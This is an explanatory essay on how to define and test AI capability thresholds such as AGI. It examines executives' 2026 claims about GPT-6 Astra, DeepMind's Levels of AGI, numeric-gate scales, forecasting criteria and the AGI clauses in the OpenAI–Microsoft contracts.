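# Testing whether an AI system has crossed a capability threshold

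## What capability levels and thresholds are

A capability level is a named stage of AI ability, and a capability threshold is the condition a system must meet to count as having reached that level. The best-known levels are narrow AI, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. A narrow system does one kind of task, an AGI has abilities about as broad as a person's, and a superintelligence outperforms people. Definitions of AGI in particular differ a good deal, and the choice of definition can have financial consequences. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, in 2019, the contract made Microsoft the preferred commercial partner for every OpenAI model short of AGI, according to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that no generally accepted test exists for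 deciding when a system has reached AGI. The society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, published that assessment because two prominent executives had just declared that AGI had been achieved.

### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate ordinary computer software and carry out long jobs such as laying out a circuit board or drafting a tax return. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended his remarks at the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there". He was less definite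 about the date. People looking back in a few years would place the creation of AGI "about this time", he said in remarks quoted in Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, and "it might be about this model". OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

Brockman explained this looseness in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI. Instead, Brockman said, AGI had become "almost this blurry thing", and somewhere among the previous model, Astra and the next one OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold". This is a prediction about people's opinions, so it could be checked with a poll, without testing Astra.

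Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, wrote on X, "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years. AGI has arrived" (quoted in the Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*; o1 is an earlier OpenAI model). Huang had said similar things before. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed counting an AI as AGI if it could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and asked Huang how many years away that was. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered, adding that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. In the same conversation, as Kahn notes, Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building another Nvidia at zero. On an earnings call over the summer, he said AGI had already arrived "for many tasks" (quoted in TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't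 really matter*), which is a narrower claim than the word "general" suggests.

Of Huang's three statements, only the one in March came with a condition that anybody could check, and Fridman had supplied it. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, observed that the September post did not mention the billion-dollar company. One analyst told Roytburg that Astra's ability to build such a company would remain hypothetical until a person or an agent had built one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, replied to Huang that the post offered "no evidence and no definitions", as quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. AGI Society similarly concluded that neither executive had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

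OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", and Brockman could have said whether Astra met that definition. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" only days earlier.

In September Brockman had named a level without saying how to measure it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a joint post of 30 November in which he and Altman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people, and that a laboratory show it has adequate safeguards before it passes each limit. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They tied the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do, but they did not say where on the perplexity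 scale it should lie or who would check.

### Capability, score, level and threshold

Discussions of AI progress tend to conflate capabilities, scores, levels and thresholds, all of which the Astra launch illustrates. A capability is something a system can do, such as operating a computer. A score is the result of one test under stated conditions. Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer operation, compared with 65.7 percent for the preceding model. A level is a named stage, and a threshold is the condition for entering it. Astra's score can't establish whether it is at a given level until somebody decides which tests count and what score on them is enough.

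OpenAI had made such a decision for a different level, the hacking ability that its safety rules call "Critical". As Fried summarises it, a model reaches this level if it can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. When OpenAI determined that Astra might meet this condition, it slowed the release to add safety testing, and then limited the strongest hacking functions to a small group of trusted testers. A sceptic can dispute whether the tests behind that designation were good, but "the AGI era" offers nothing so specific to dispute.

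### Narrow, general and superhuman

Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* distinguishes how well a system performs from how widely it performs, a distinction that announcements often blur. Musser compares a pocket calculator with the first large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The calculator is superhuman but narrow, because it does arithmetic better than any person and does nothing else. The early models were general, because a user could ask them about almost anything, but they were barely articulate and did most things poorly.

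When the two dimensions are considered separately, the date of AGI can move by years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, puts it before Astra: "We got AGI when we started to have language". Engineers train a language model on one narrow task, predicting the next word of a text, much as they might train a chess program on chess. But he argues that predicting text well takes grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world. A model that has acquired both can attempt an open-ended set of requests that nobody trained it for, which is enough to make it general if generality means range.

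Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet. It should read far less than people do and learn and reason much better. Ben Goertzel, who helped to launch the term AGI, tried Astra and found that it did only what Goertzel could do alone, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Agüera y Arcas is looking at range, Bach at efficiency of learning and Goertzel at originality, so they could accept the same test results for Astra and still disagree. Another benchmark result would not settle the disagreement unless they first agreed on which property they mean by "general".

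Popular usage adds to the confusion by treating AGI as a synonym for superintelligence. Goertzel and others always expected machines to surpass people, and Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point" on the way. Most definitions of AGI still refer to that level, so a test of AGI needs to involve people in some way.

### Where the terms came from

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, coined "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper for a conference on nanotechnology. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in nearly any operation. The paper was largely forgotten. A few years later, Ben Goertzel was preparing a book on systems that could handle many kinds of problems and wanted a name to distinguish them from the single-task programs then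 in fashion. Goertzel considered "real AI" and "strong AI" but chose "artificial general intelligence" at the suggestion of Shane Legg, who had come up with the phrase independently and later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind.

In the book, Goertzel defined AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems that were unknown to them when they were built. Kahn asks what degree is reasonable and which problems count. Legg's more recent definition, an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do, doesn't specify which things or which people. This vagueness mattered little at first, because Legg and Goertzel needed a label for a research programme. It started to cause problems when companies made AGI a milestone they could announce.

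In his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", the British mathematician I. J. Good set out the idea of a machine that improves itself. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

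The first part of Good's argument follows almost directly from the definition. The explosion needs an extra premise, that each new machine improves on its predecessor by enough to keep the process going. Each machine might design a better one, but with gains that shrink towards nothing. Good's reasoning does not rule that out, and we could only find out which course a real sequence of machines is taking by measuring it.

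### Construct, operationalisation and validity

Test designers, who are mostly psychologists, distinguish between a property and a measurement of it. They call the unobserved property that a test is meant to measure the construct. In a driving test, the construct is the candidate's ability to drive safely. The examiner cannot observe that ability directly and sees only how the candidate drives one route for perhaps 40 minutes.

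Operationalising the construct means turning it into a stated procedure with an observable result. In the British driving test, the examiner counts faults, and a candidate passes with no more than 15 minor faults and no serious ones. The limit of 15 is the pass mark, which turns the count into a yes or no. A candidate with 15 minor faults drives about as well as one with 16, but only the first can pass.

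Validity is the degree to which evidence supports what people take a test result to mean. If passing a driving test is to mean that someone drives safely, new drivers who passed should have fewer crashes than similar people who drive without having passed, including at night and on roads the examiner never chose. If a candidate has memorised the local test route, a pass is weaker evidence of safe driving, even when the examiner counts every fault correctly. Validity also depends on the conclusion being drawn, since the same pass may be good evidence that someone can drive a small car across town but poor evidence that they can drive a lorry over the Alps.

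The driving test can be short because examiners can assume abilities that people share. They do not check whether a candidate can tell a pedestrian from a poster of a pedestrian, because any adult who sees well enough to drive can do so. A machine need not share any of these abilities. A good result on one ability may also imply different things about the others in a person and in a model. Brain damage can take away a person's speech but leave the ability to do mathematics or play chess, whereas Agüera y Arcas argues that linguistic and reasoning abilities do not separate cleanly in language models.

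In 1950, before the field of AI had its name, Turing set aside the question of what intelligence is and proposed a now-famous operationalisation. A machine would count as intelligent if a judge, reading a typed conversation, could not reliably tell it from a person. Brockman described this to Stratechery as an "operational definition". The procedure is clear and anyone can observe the outcome. In the mid-1960s, however, an MIT chatbot named Eliza convinced some users that it understood them, largely by following fixed rules and replying with questions such as "Why do you think that is?" Kahn recounts that in 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman passed a live Turing test competition, though it too lacked most human cognitive abilities. The competition followed its rules and produced a definite result, but the test lacked validity because passing it did not show that the chatbot was intelligent.

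### Two claims and the evidence they need

The first claim to judge is "this system is general", and the evidence for it has to be about the system in question. Within days of the two executives' statements, OpenAI disclosed an AI-generated proof addressing the Navier–Stokes problem, a well-known question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model found the proof, while Astra formalised and verified it. The proof is impressive evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show that Astra could have found it.

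Someone then has to define "general" and specify what would count as falling short. The tasks should cover the full range of that definition, including things the model may do badly, and a stated group of people should attempt the same tasks. The testers also have to report their conditions, which can change the score. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, Astra scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent depending on whether the surrounding software let it keep its reasoning between moves. Even if a model passes such a test, the testers would need further evidence that the ability carries over to work outside it.

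The second claim is "this system improves itself more with each round". This process is usually called recursive self-improvement, which Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* describes as AI systems helping to develop newer and more capable versions of themselves. AI systems already routinely provide some of this help. OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training. It also used its own model to help design a chip, Jalapeño, and Brockman told Stratechery that the model found optimisations that were on the engineers' list but that they would never have reached. These are real contributions to AI development, but they do not show how much they improved the next system, let alone whether the gain after that was larger.

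The phrase "more with each round" refers to the size of successive gains. Let $C_0$, $C_1$ and $C_2$ stand for the measured capability of three successive versions. Improvement requires only that $C_1 - C_0$ and $C_2 - C_1$ are both positive, but the claim also requires that $C_2 - C_1$ is larger than $C_1 - C_0$. Testing it takes at least three versions, because two versions give only one gain, however large, and nothing to compare it with.

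Whether progress seems to be slowing or accelerating can also depend on the scale. Suppose that three successive versions of a system solve 60, 80 and 90 percent of a set of tasks. The gains are 20 points and then 10, so progress seems to be slowing. But the failure rate halves each time, from 40 to 20 to 10 percent, which looks steady. The average number of tasks per failure rises from 2.5 to 5 to 10, so on that scale progress seems to be accelerating. Anyone who makes a claim about the pace of progress has to choose a scale, preferably before seeing the results, and defend it.

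Finally, the gain has to come from the AI's own contribution. Astra was OpenAI's largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips, so its improvement over its predecessor might come largely from the hardware and only a little from the models that helped train it. To separate the AI's contribution from the hardware's, a researcher would need to estimate what the same people with the same chips would have produced without the AI's help.

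## Writing a level down as a testable criterion

Writing a criterion for a capability level requires deciding what to count, whom to compare the system with, and how to settle disagreements about the result. Existing schemes differ mostly in which of these decisions they leave to whoever runs the test.

### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposed a scheme called Levels of AGI. The scheme rates a system on performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it does that well. The examples in the table come from the paper and date from 2023.

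| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | calculator software | people doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none |
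| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

From level 2 upwards, a system is compared with adults who have the skill in question. For writing in English, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. This makes "Competent AGI", at level 2, more demanding than it sounds, because such a system would have a wider range of skills than almost any individual. Few people, if any, match the median skilled adult at translation, accounting, programming and most other cognitive tasks.

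Morris and colleagues did not always apply this rule. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, but most people are not skilled at drawing. It might have been rated a level or two lower if they had compared it with professional illustrators. They describe their placements as approximate and say that unambiguous ones will require a standard set of tasks.

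The scheme rests on six principles, which the group drew from a review of nine earlier definitions:

1. A definition should concern what a system can do and not how it does it, so an AGI needs neither consciousness nor a brain-like design.
2. It should cover both performance and generality.
3. It should require cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical tasks.
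4. Showing that a system can do the tasks should be enough, even if nobody has deployed it, because legal or social obstacles may keep a capable system out of use.
5. The test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life, a property called ecological validity, even if that makes them harder to score.
6. A definition should mark stages on the way to AGI and beyond, and not just one finishing line.

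The fourth principle, potential, can conflict with the fifth, ecological validity. Morris and colleagues suggest that DALL-E 2, which they rate as Expert in theory, may be only Competent in practice because most users can't write the prompts that produce its best output. The same model could therefore receive different levels depending on whether testers have a specialist write the prompts to measure potential or recruit ordinary users for ecological validity.

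The sixth principle makes it possible to place rival definitions of AGI on one scale. Agüera y Arcas thinks that language models became AGI when they acquired language, which matches what Morris and colleagues call Emerging AGI. Legg's definition, an agent that can do the cognitive things people typically do, fits Competent AGI. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's charter definition at Exceptional AGI, three levels above Emerging AGI. People who disagree about whether a model is an AGI may therefore agree about its level.

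Morris and colleagues put autonomy on a separate scale because a capable system does not have to act on its own. The scale's six levels are no AI, AI as a tool, AI as a consultant, AI as a collaborator, AI as an expert that leads the work, and AI as a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but people still choose which level to use. A driving instructor, for example, might want a car with no automation even after fully self-driving cars become common. A system that outperformed 99 percent of skilled adults but acted only on request could therefore be an Exceptional AGI, yet it would arguably fail OpenAI's charter definition, which requires "highly autonomous systems".

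### What counts as "most" tasks

The percentiles make the performance half of the scheme fairly exact, but Morris and colleagues leave three questions about generality open: which tasks belong in the set, what share of them a system must master, and whether some are compulsory. They did not propose a benchmark, partly because they wanted people from other organisations and disciplines to help design one.

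Suppose testers agree on 200 cognitive tasks, and a system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 120 of them. If "most" means more than half, the system needs to pass 101 tasks and qualifies as a Competent AGI. If it means at least 90 percent, the system needs to pass 180 and remains an Emerging AGI.

Both readings have some support in the paper. Morris and colleagues define Competent AGI by performance on "most cognitive tasks", and they write that a system passing the majority of a future benchmark can be assumed, for practical purposes, to have reached the level. But they also expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100. They mention 90 percent as a possible rule but don't adopt it. Elsewhere they write that identifying tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot is enough to show that it is not an AGI at some level. A critic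 could reject the system in the example on that basis by citing a handful of its 80 failures.

The answers to the other two open questions can also change the verdict. If learning a new skill is compulsory, a system that can't do it fails even with 199 passes. The verdict also depends on how testers divide up the tasks. Suppose that 100 of the 120 passes are on closely related kinds of writing, which another group of testers would merge into 10 tasks. The system then passes 30 tasks out of 110, or 27 percent, and fails even the lenient rule.

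Because nobody can list everything that a general intelligence might do, Morris and colleagues recommend a "living benchmark", with an agreed procedure for adding tasks. New tasks make it harder for a developer to tune a model to the test. But a system could qualify one year and fail the next without having changed, which would be awkward if a contract or a law depended on the result.

### A scale with numeric gates

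In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, Chojecki (2025) criticised popular ladders of AI progress for being descriptive and lacking conditions that a tester could check. The scale is named after the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who ranked civilisations by how much energy they can harness. Chojecki scores a system from 0 to 1 on each of ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision, coordination, embodiment (for robots), accuracy of its probability estimates, and economic throughput. The overall index is a weighted geometric mean of these scores. It focuses on what a deployed agent gets done, whereas the ten-domain AGI score follows a theory of human cognition.

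The self-improvement coefficient, $\kappa = dC/dR$, is the gain in the index $C$ per unit of resources $R$ spent. "Closure" tests check whether a system can maintain and expand its capabilities on its own. To pass maintenance closure, it must keep most of its index score for a set number of days while interfaces and software libraries change and nobody patches it. To pass expansion closure, it must find, install and use a new family of tools, and the resulting gain must disappear when testers remove the tools.

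| Level | Main gates |
|---|---|
| AAI-0, fixed automation | autonomy of at least 0.95 on scripted work; almost no planning; no self-revision; fails after minor changes to its environment |
| AAI-1, agentic language model | autonomy of at least 0.5 on bounded tasks; planning of at least 0.3; at least three tools, with 60 percent success under mild changes; no self-revision |
| AAI-2, self-improving AI | $\kappa$ above zero for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain; some self-revision, with a record of each change; keeps 80 percent of its index for seven days without human patches |
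| AAI-3, "baby AGI" | $\kappa$ at or above a set value $\kappa^*$ in several domains; planning of at least 0.7; coordination of at least 0.5; remembers projects for 30 days; expansion closure |
| AAI-4, full AGI | parity with human professionals in all families of tasks; planning of at least 0.9; coordination of at least 0.7; sustained $\kappa$ at or above $\kappa^*$; costs competitive with expert teams; both closures |

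With gates like these, two testers who agree on the measurements should usually agree on the level. The numbers are harder to defend. Chojecki calls them defaults that each domain may tighten over time, and presents the gates without explaining why the period is seven days rather than three or thirty. Chojecki also leaves the value of $\kappa^*$, on which AAI-3 and AAI-4 both depend, for the auditor to publish in advance. One gate for AAI-5, a further level for superintelligence, requires a clear lead over expert teams in at least 95 percent of task families and also in every family. Chojecki acknowledges that the second condition makes the first redundant but keeps the 95 percent "as a reminder".

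The seven-day condition also gives odd results. A system whose index rises by 0.001 every day for a week meets it, provided that the measurements are precise enough to distinguish so small a gain from zero. A system that gains 0.05 a day for six days and then loses 0.001 on the seventh fails, although it has improved more than 40 times as much. The condition also does not require the daily gains to grow.

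Even an apparently hard number such as 0.9 for planning depends on a choice. Testers convert a raw result $r$ to the scale from 0 to 1 with two anchors, a baseline $L$ and a target $U$:

$$x = \frac{r - L}{U - L}$$

They then clip the result to between 0 and 1. With a raw planning result of 0.7 and a baseline of 0.2, a system scores 0.83 and misses the AAI-4 gate if the testers set the target at 0.8, but scores 1 and passes if they set it at 0.7. Chojecki suggests a well-tuned language model as the baseline and a team of experts as the target, and requires testers to publish both and hold them fixed for the period of a leaderboard. This prevents testers from moving the anchors after seeing the results, but they still have to choose them.

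The geometric mean causes a different problem. It multiplies the scores, so a zero on any axis with weight makes the index zero. Chojecki intended this to penalize lopsided systems. But the gates for AAI-1 set self-revision at zero, so every system at that level has an index of zero, however well it plans or uses tools. The gates also don't settle how many tasks count as "most." For AAI-4, the main gate requires parity in all families of tasks, but a table of default thresholds sets the generality score at 0.9. If there were 20 families and the score were the fraction at parity, a system with parity in 18 would meet the table's threshold but fail the gate.

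Chojecki also proves that an AAI-3 system will reach AAI-4 and then AAI-5 in finite time, assuming, among other things, that every axis below its threshold keeps rising by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources. If $\rho$ is that minimum rate, an axis that starts at $x_0$ reaches its threshold $\theta$ after at most $(\theta - x_0)/\rho$ units. The proof doesn't show whether any real system would keep improving at such a rate, which is most of what people dispute about recursive self-improvement.

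### Fixed lists of tasks

Another approach is to name tasks and see whether a machine can do them. In 2022 Gary Marcus, the critic who replied to Huang, proposed five: understand a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a bug-free program of 10,000 lines, and translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. Morris and colleagues welcomed attaching a test to a definition. They thought failing some of the tasks might show that a system is not an AGI, but doubted that passing all five would show that it is one.

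In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, based on a longer list of tasks. The list drops the kitchen task, keeps the other four and adds six. The new tasks are writing accurate short biographies, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours, writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays, and making Nobel-quality scientific discoveries. If a panel of judges decides that AI systems can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000.

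The bet still has a year to run, and some of the tasks look much closer than they did in 2024. Astra's formalisation of the Navier–Stokes proof is strong evidence for the proof-translation task, although that task refers to arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature. Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games depended heavily on the surrounding software, so the verdict on the video game task may depend on what software the judges allow. The Navier–Stokes proof could also count towards the discovery task, but there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges would have to decide what "Nobel quality" means there. The coding task seems objective but may be the hardest to certify, because a 10,000-line program can pass every test and still have bugs.

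Metaculus, a forecasting website, needs conditions that strangers can check years after a question opens, and its two best-known questions about AGI are correspondingly literal. The one on "weakly general" AI asks for a single system that does four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest;
- score at least 90 percent on a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to;
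- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, having seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

These conditions no longer work well. The Loebner contest stopped running after 2019, so for the first condition somebody now has to judge what would have won it. The limit on SAT exams was presumably meant to prevent memorisation, but developers soon began training models on large parts of the internet, where such exams are easy to find. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored at about the 89th percentile on SAT mathematics, well above the required level, yet nobody could plausibly claim that it had seen fewer than ten exams. A system might now fail the question because of how its developers trained it, even if it is far better at mathematics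 than the question requires.

The stricter Metaculus question requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, direct a robot to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions, and score at least 90 percent on a set of interview-style programming problems. The system must also average at least 90 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75 percent in every subject. Gema and colleagues checked a sample of MMLU questions in 2024 and found errors in 57 percent of the virology questions they checked. A system might therefore have to reproduce some of the exam's mistakes to reach 75 percent in virology, and one that knew more virology could score lower. Correcting the answer key would change the condition on which forecasters had based their predictions.

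### Economic criteria and the Microsoft agreements

OpenAI's charter definition requires a system to outperform humans in general at "most economically valuable work." Morris and colleagues like that it focuses on results and that economic value can be measured. But they note that some abilities associated with intelligence have no clear price, and that a system produces economic value only after people put it to use.

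The word "most" is again ambiguous, because work can be counted in several ways. If a system outperforms people in occupations that account for 55 percent of all wages but only 35 percent of all workers, it does most economically valuable work when measured by wages but not when measured by number of workers. The charter also leaves unclear whether physical work counts. Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as performing most economically valuable cognitive tasks "as well or better than a human". That version excludes physical work such as plumbing and requires only that the system match humans, so a system could meet it years before it met the charter's wording.

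In July 2024, OpenAI managers reportedly described five stages of AI to employees: chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems at a human level, agents that can take actions, "innovators" that make inventions, and systems that can do the work of an entire organisation. They said OpenAI was about to reach the second. The stages describe roles without specifying a percentile or list of tasks, and readers disagreed about where AGI belongs among them. The Decoder matched the charter definition to the fifth stage, whereas Fortune (2024) asked whether AGI might be the fourth and where superintelligence would go. The numbering also implies that abilities arrive in order. A system that had made an important invention but couldn't reliably book a flight would seem to have reached the fourth stage without completing the third.

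Some economic tests are much more specific. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn that into $1 million within several months. A bank statement would show whether it had succeeded, as it would for Fridman's billion-dollar company. But a program that could only trade might pass. Morris and colleagues consider the test narrower than the charter definition and worry that it rewards an AI for pursuing profit alone.

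In OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, money depended on the definition of AGI. The 2019 contract, which became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, defined AGI in nearly the same words as the charter, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once AGI was reached, and until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened. According to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Futurism, some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", but Microsoft agreed to it because it was so far behind in AI. OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer, though AGI is a much broader term than that achievement would justify.

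A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly added a financial condition. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report in The Information that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That figure was based on what the investors were entitled to, not on a view about intelligence. A very successful narrow product might earn that much, while a general system that OpenAI gave away would earn nothing. The condition was also less precise than it looks, because it referred to the ability to generate the profits, and the companies could have disputed whether a system had that ability long before anyone earned the money.

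In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft (2025) did not say who would sit on the panel or what test they would apply. Microsoft's rights to models and products would no longer depend on whether AGI arrived and would run to 2032, but OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft only until the panel confirmed AGI. The companies also set a limit on a measurable quantity, the computing power Microsoft could use in its own attempts to build AGI with OpenAI's technology.

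These terms lasted six months. Under the amended agreement of 27 April 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032 (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause had ended, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported its removal. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) added that the agreement had dropped the panel and any formal duty to announce AGI. On 28 July, Malik (2026) reported in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that the companies had revised the partnership again and that Microsoft had given up exclusive access. The April agreement had already ended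 exclusivity, so this may be the same deal. The April terms appear to be in force as of December 2026, so Brockman's welcome to "the AGI era" in September seems not to have changed what OpenAI owes Microsoft.

AGI may still matter in OpenAI's contract with another investor. In February 2026, Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes reported in *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* that part of Amazon's planned investment might depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI. Amazon's later filings list a milestone that would oblige it to invest the rest within five business days, but GeekWire found that the definition was redacted.

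Replacing judgement with a number makes a criterion easier to apply, but the number will look arbitrary unless someone can show that systems just above it differ in some important way from systems just below. OpenAI and Microsoft first tried a definition close to what people mean by AGI, then a profit figure, then a panel. The definition left the decision to one interested party, the profit figure had little to do with generality, and the panel would have had to supply the judgement missing from the definition. Marcus and Brundage could have counted book sales or prizes, which anyone can check, but they cared about quality and so needed judges. Morris and colleagues declined to turn "most" into a percentage because they had no evidence for a particular one, whereas Chojecki supplied the numbers and left others to justify them.

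## Choosing the tasks and combining the scores

A score for general ability depends on which tasks the testers include and how much each one counts. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, replaced some popular benchmarks in its Intelligence Index with new tests, including CritPT, a set of 71 research problems in physics. The best model at the time scored 11.5 percent on CritPT, according to VentureBeat. If an index averages ten tests, replacing a test where a model scores 90 percent with one where it scores 11.5 percent lowers the model's average by almost 8 points, even though the model hasn't changed.

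### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoided choosing tasks by including all of them. They describe a task as an environment that sends an agent observations and rewards and receives its actions. In one example, a player repeatedly guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the player should always guess one. If they are biased, a good player will notice and change the guess, so even this small game tests learning. Legg and Hutter think that almost any game, puzzle or exam can take this form.

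They define the universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

- $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $\mu$ is one of them.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of $\mu$, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
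- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of $\mu$. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one has a weight of about one-millionth.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test. The weights are meant to favour agents that likewise prefer simple explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights.

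Under these weights, the chess computer Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence. It excels in one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and fails to exploit even trivial patterns elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. This fits the usual view that Deep Blue is narrow. But they suspect that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. A "human-level" threshold on this scale could therefore be surprisingly low.

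Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment would mean checking all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. Legg and Hutter therefore present the formula as a definition rather than a test. They suggest approximating it by generating random programs, testing the agent in the environments they describe, and weighting each result by the program's length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) took up this problem and acknowledged that building a practical test was "not straightforward". Any such test also covers only a finite sample of environments, so the testers must again choose tasks.

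The weights also depend on the choice of reference machine, which is in effect a programming language, because a program's length varies with the language it is written in. Switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program, the length of a translator between the two. But a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Legg and Hutter knew that a switch could change how agents rank, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple.

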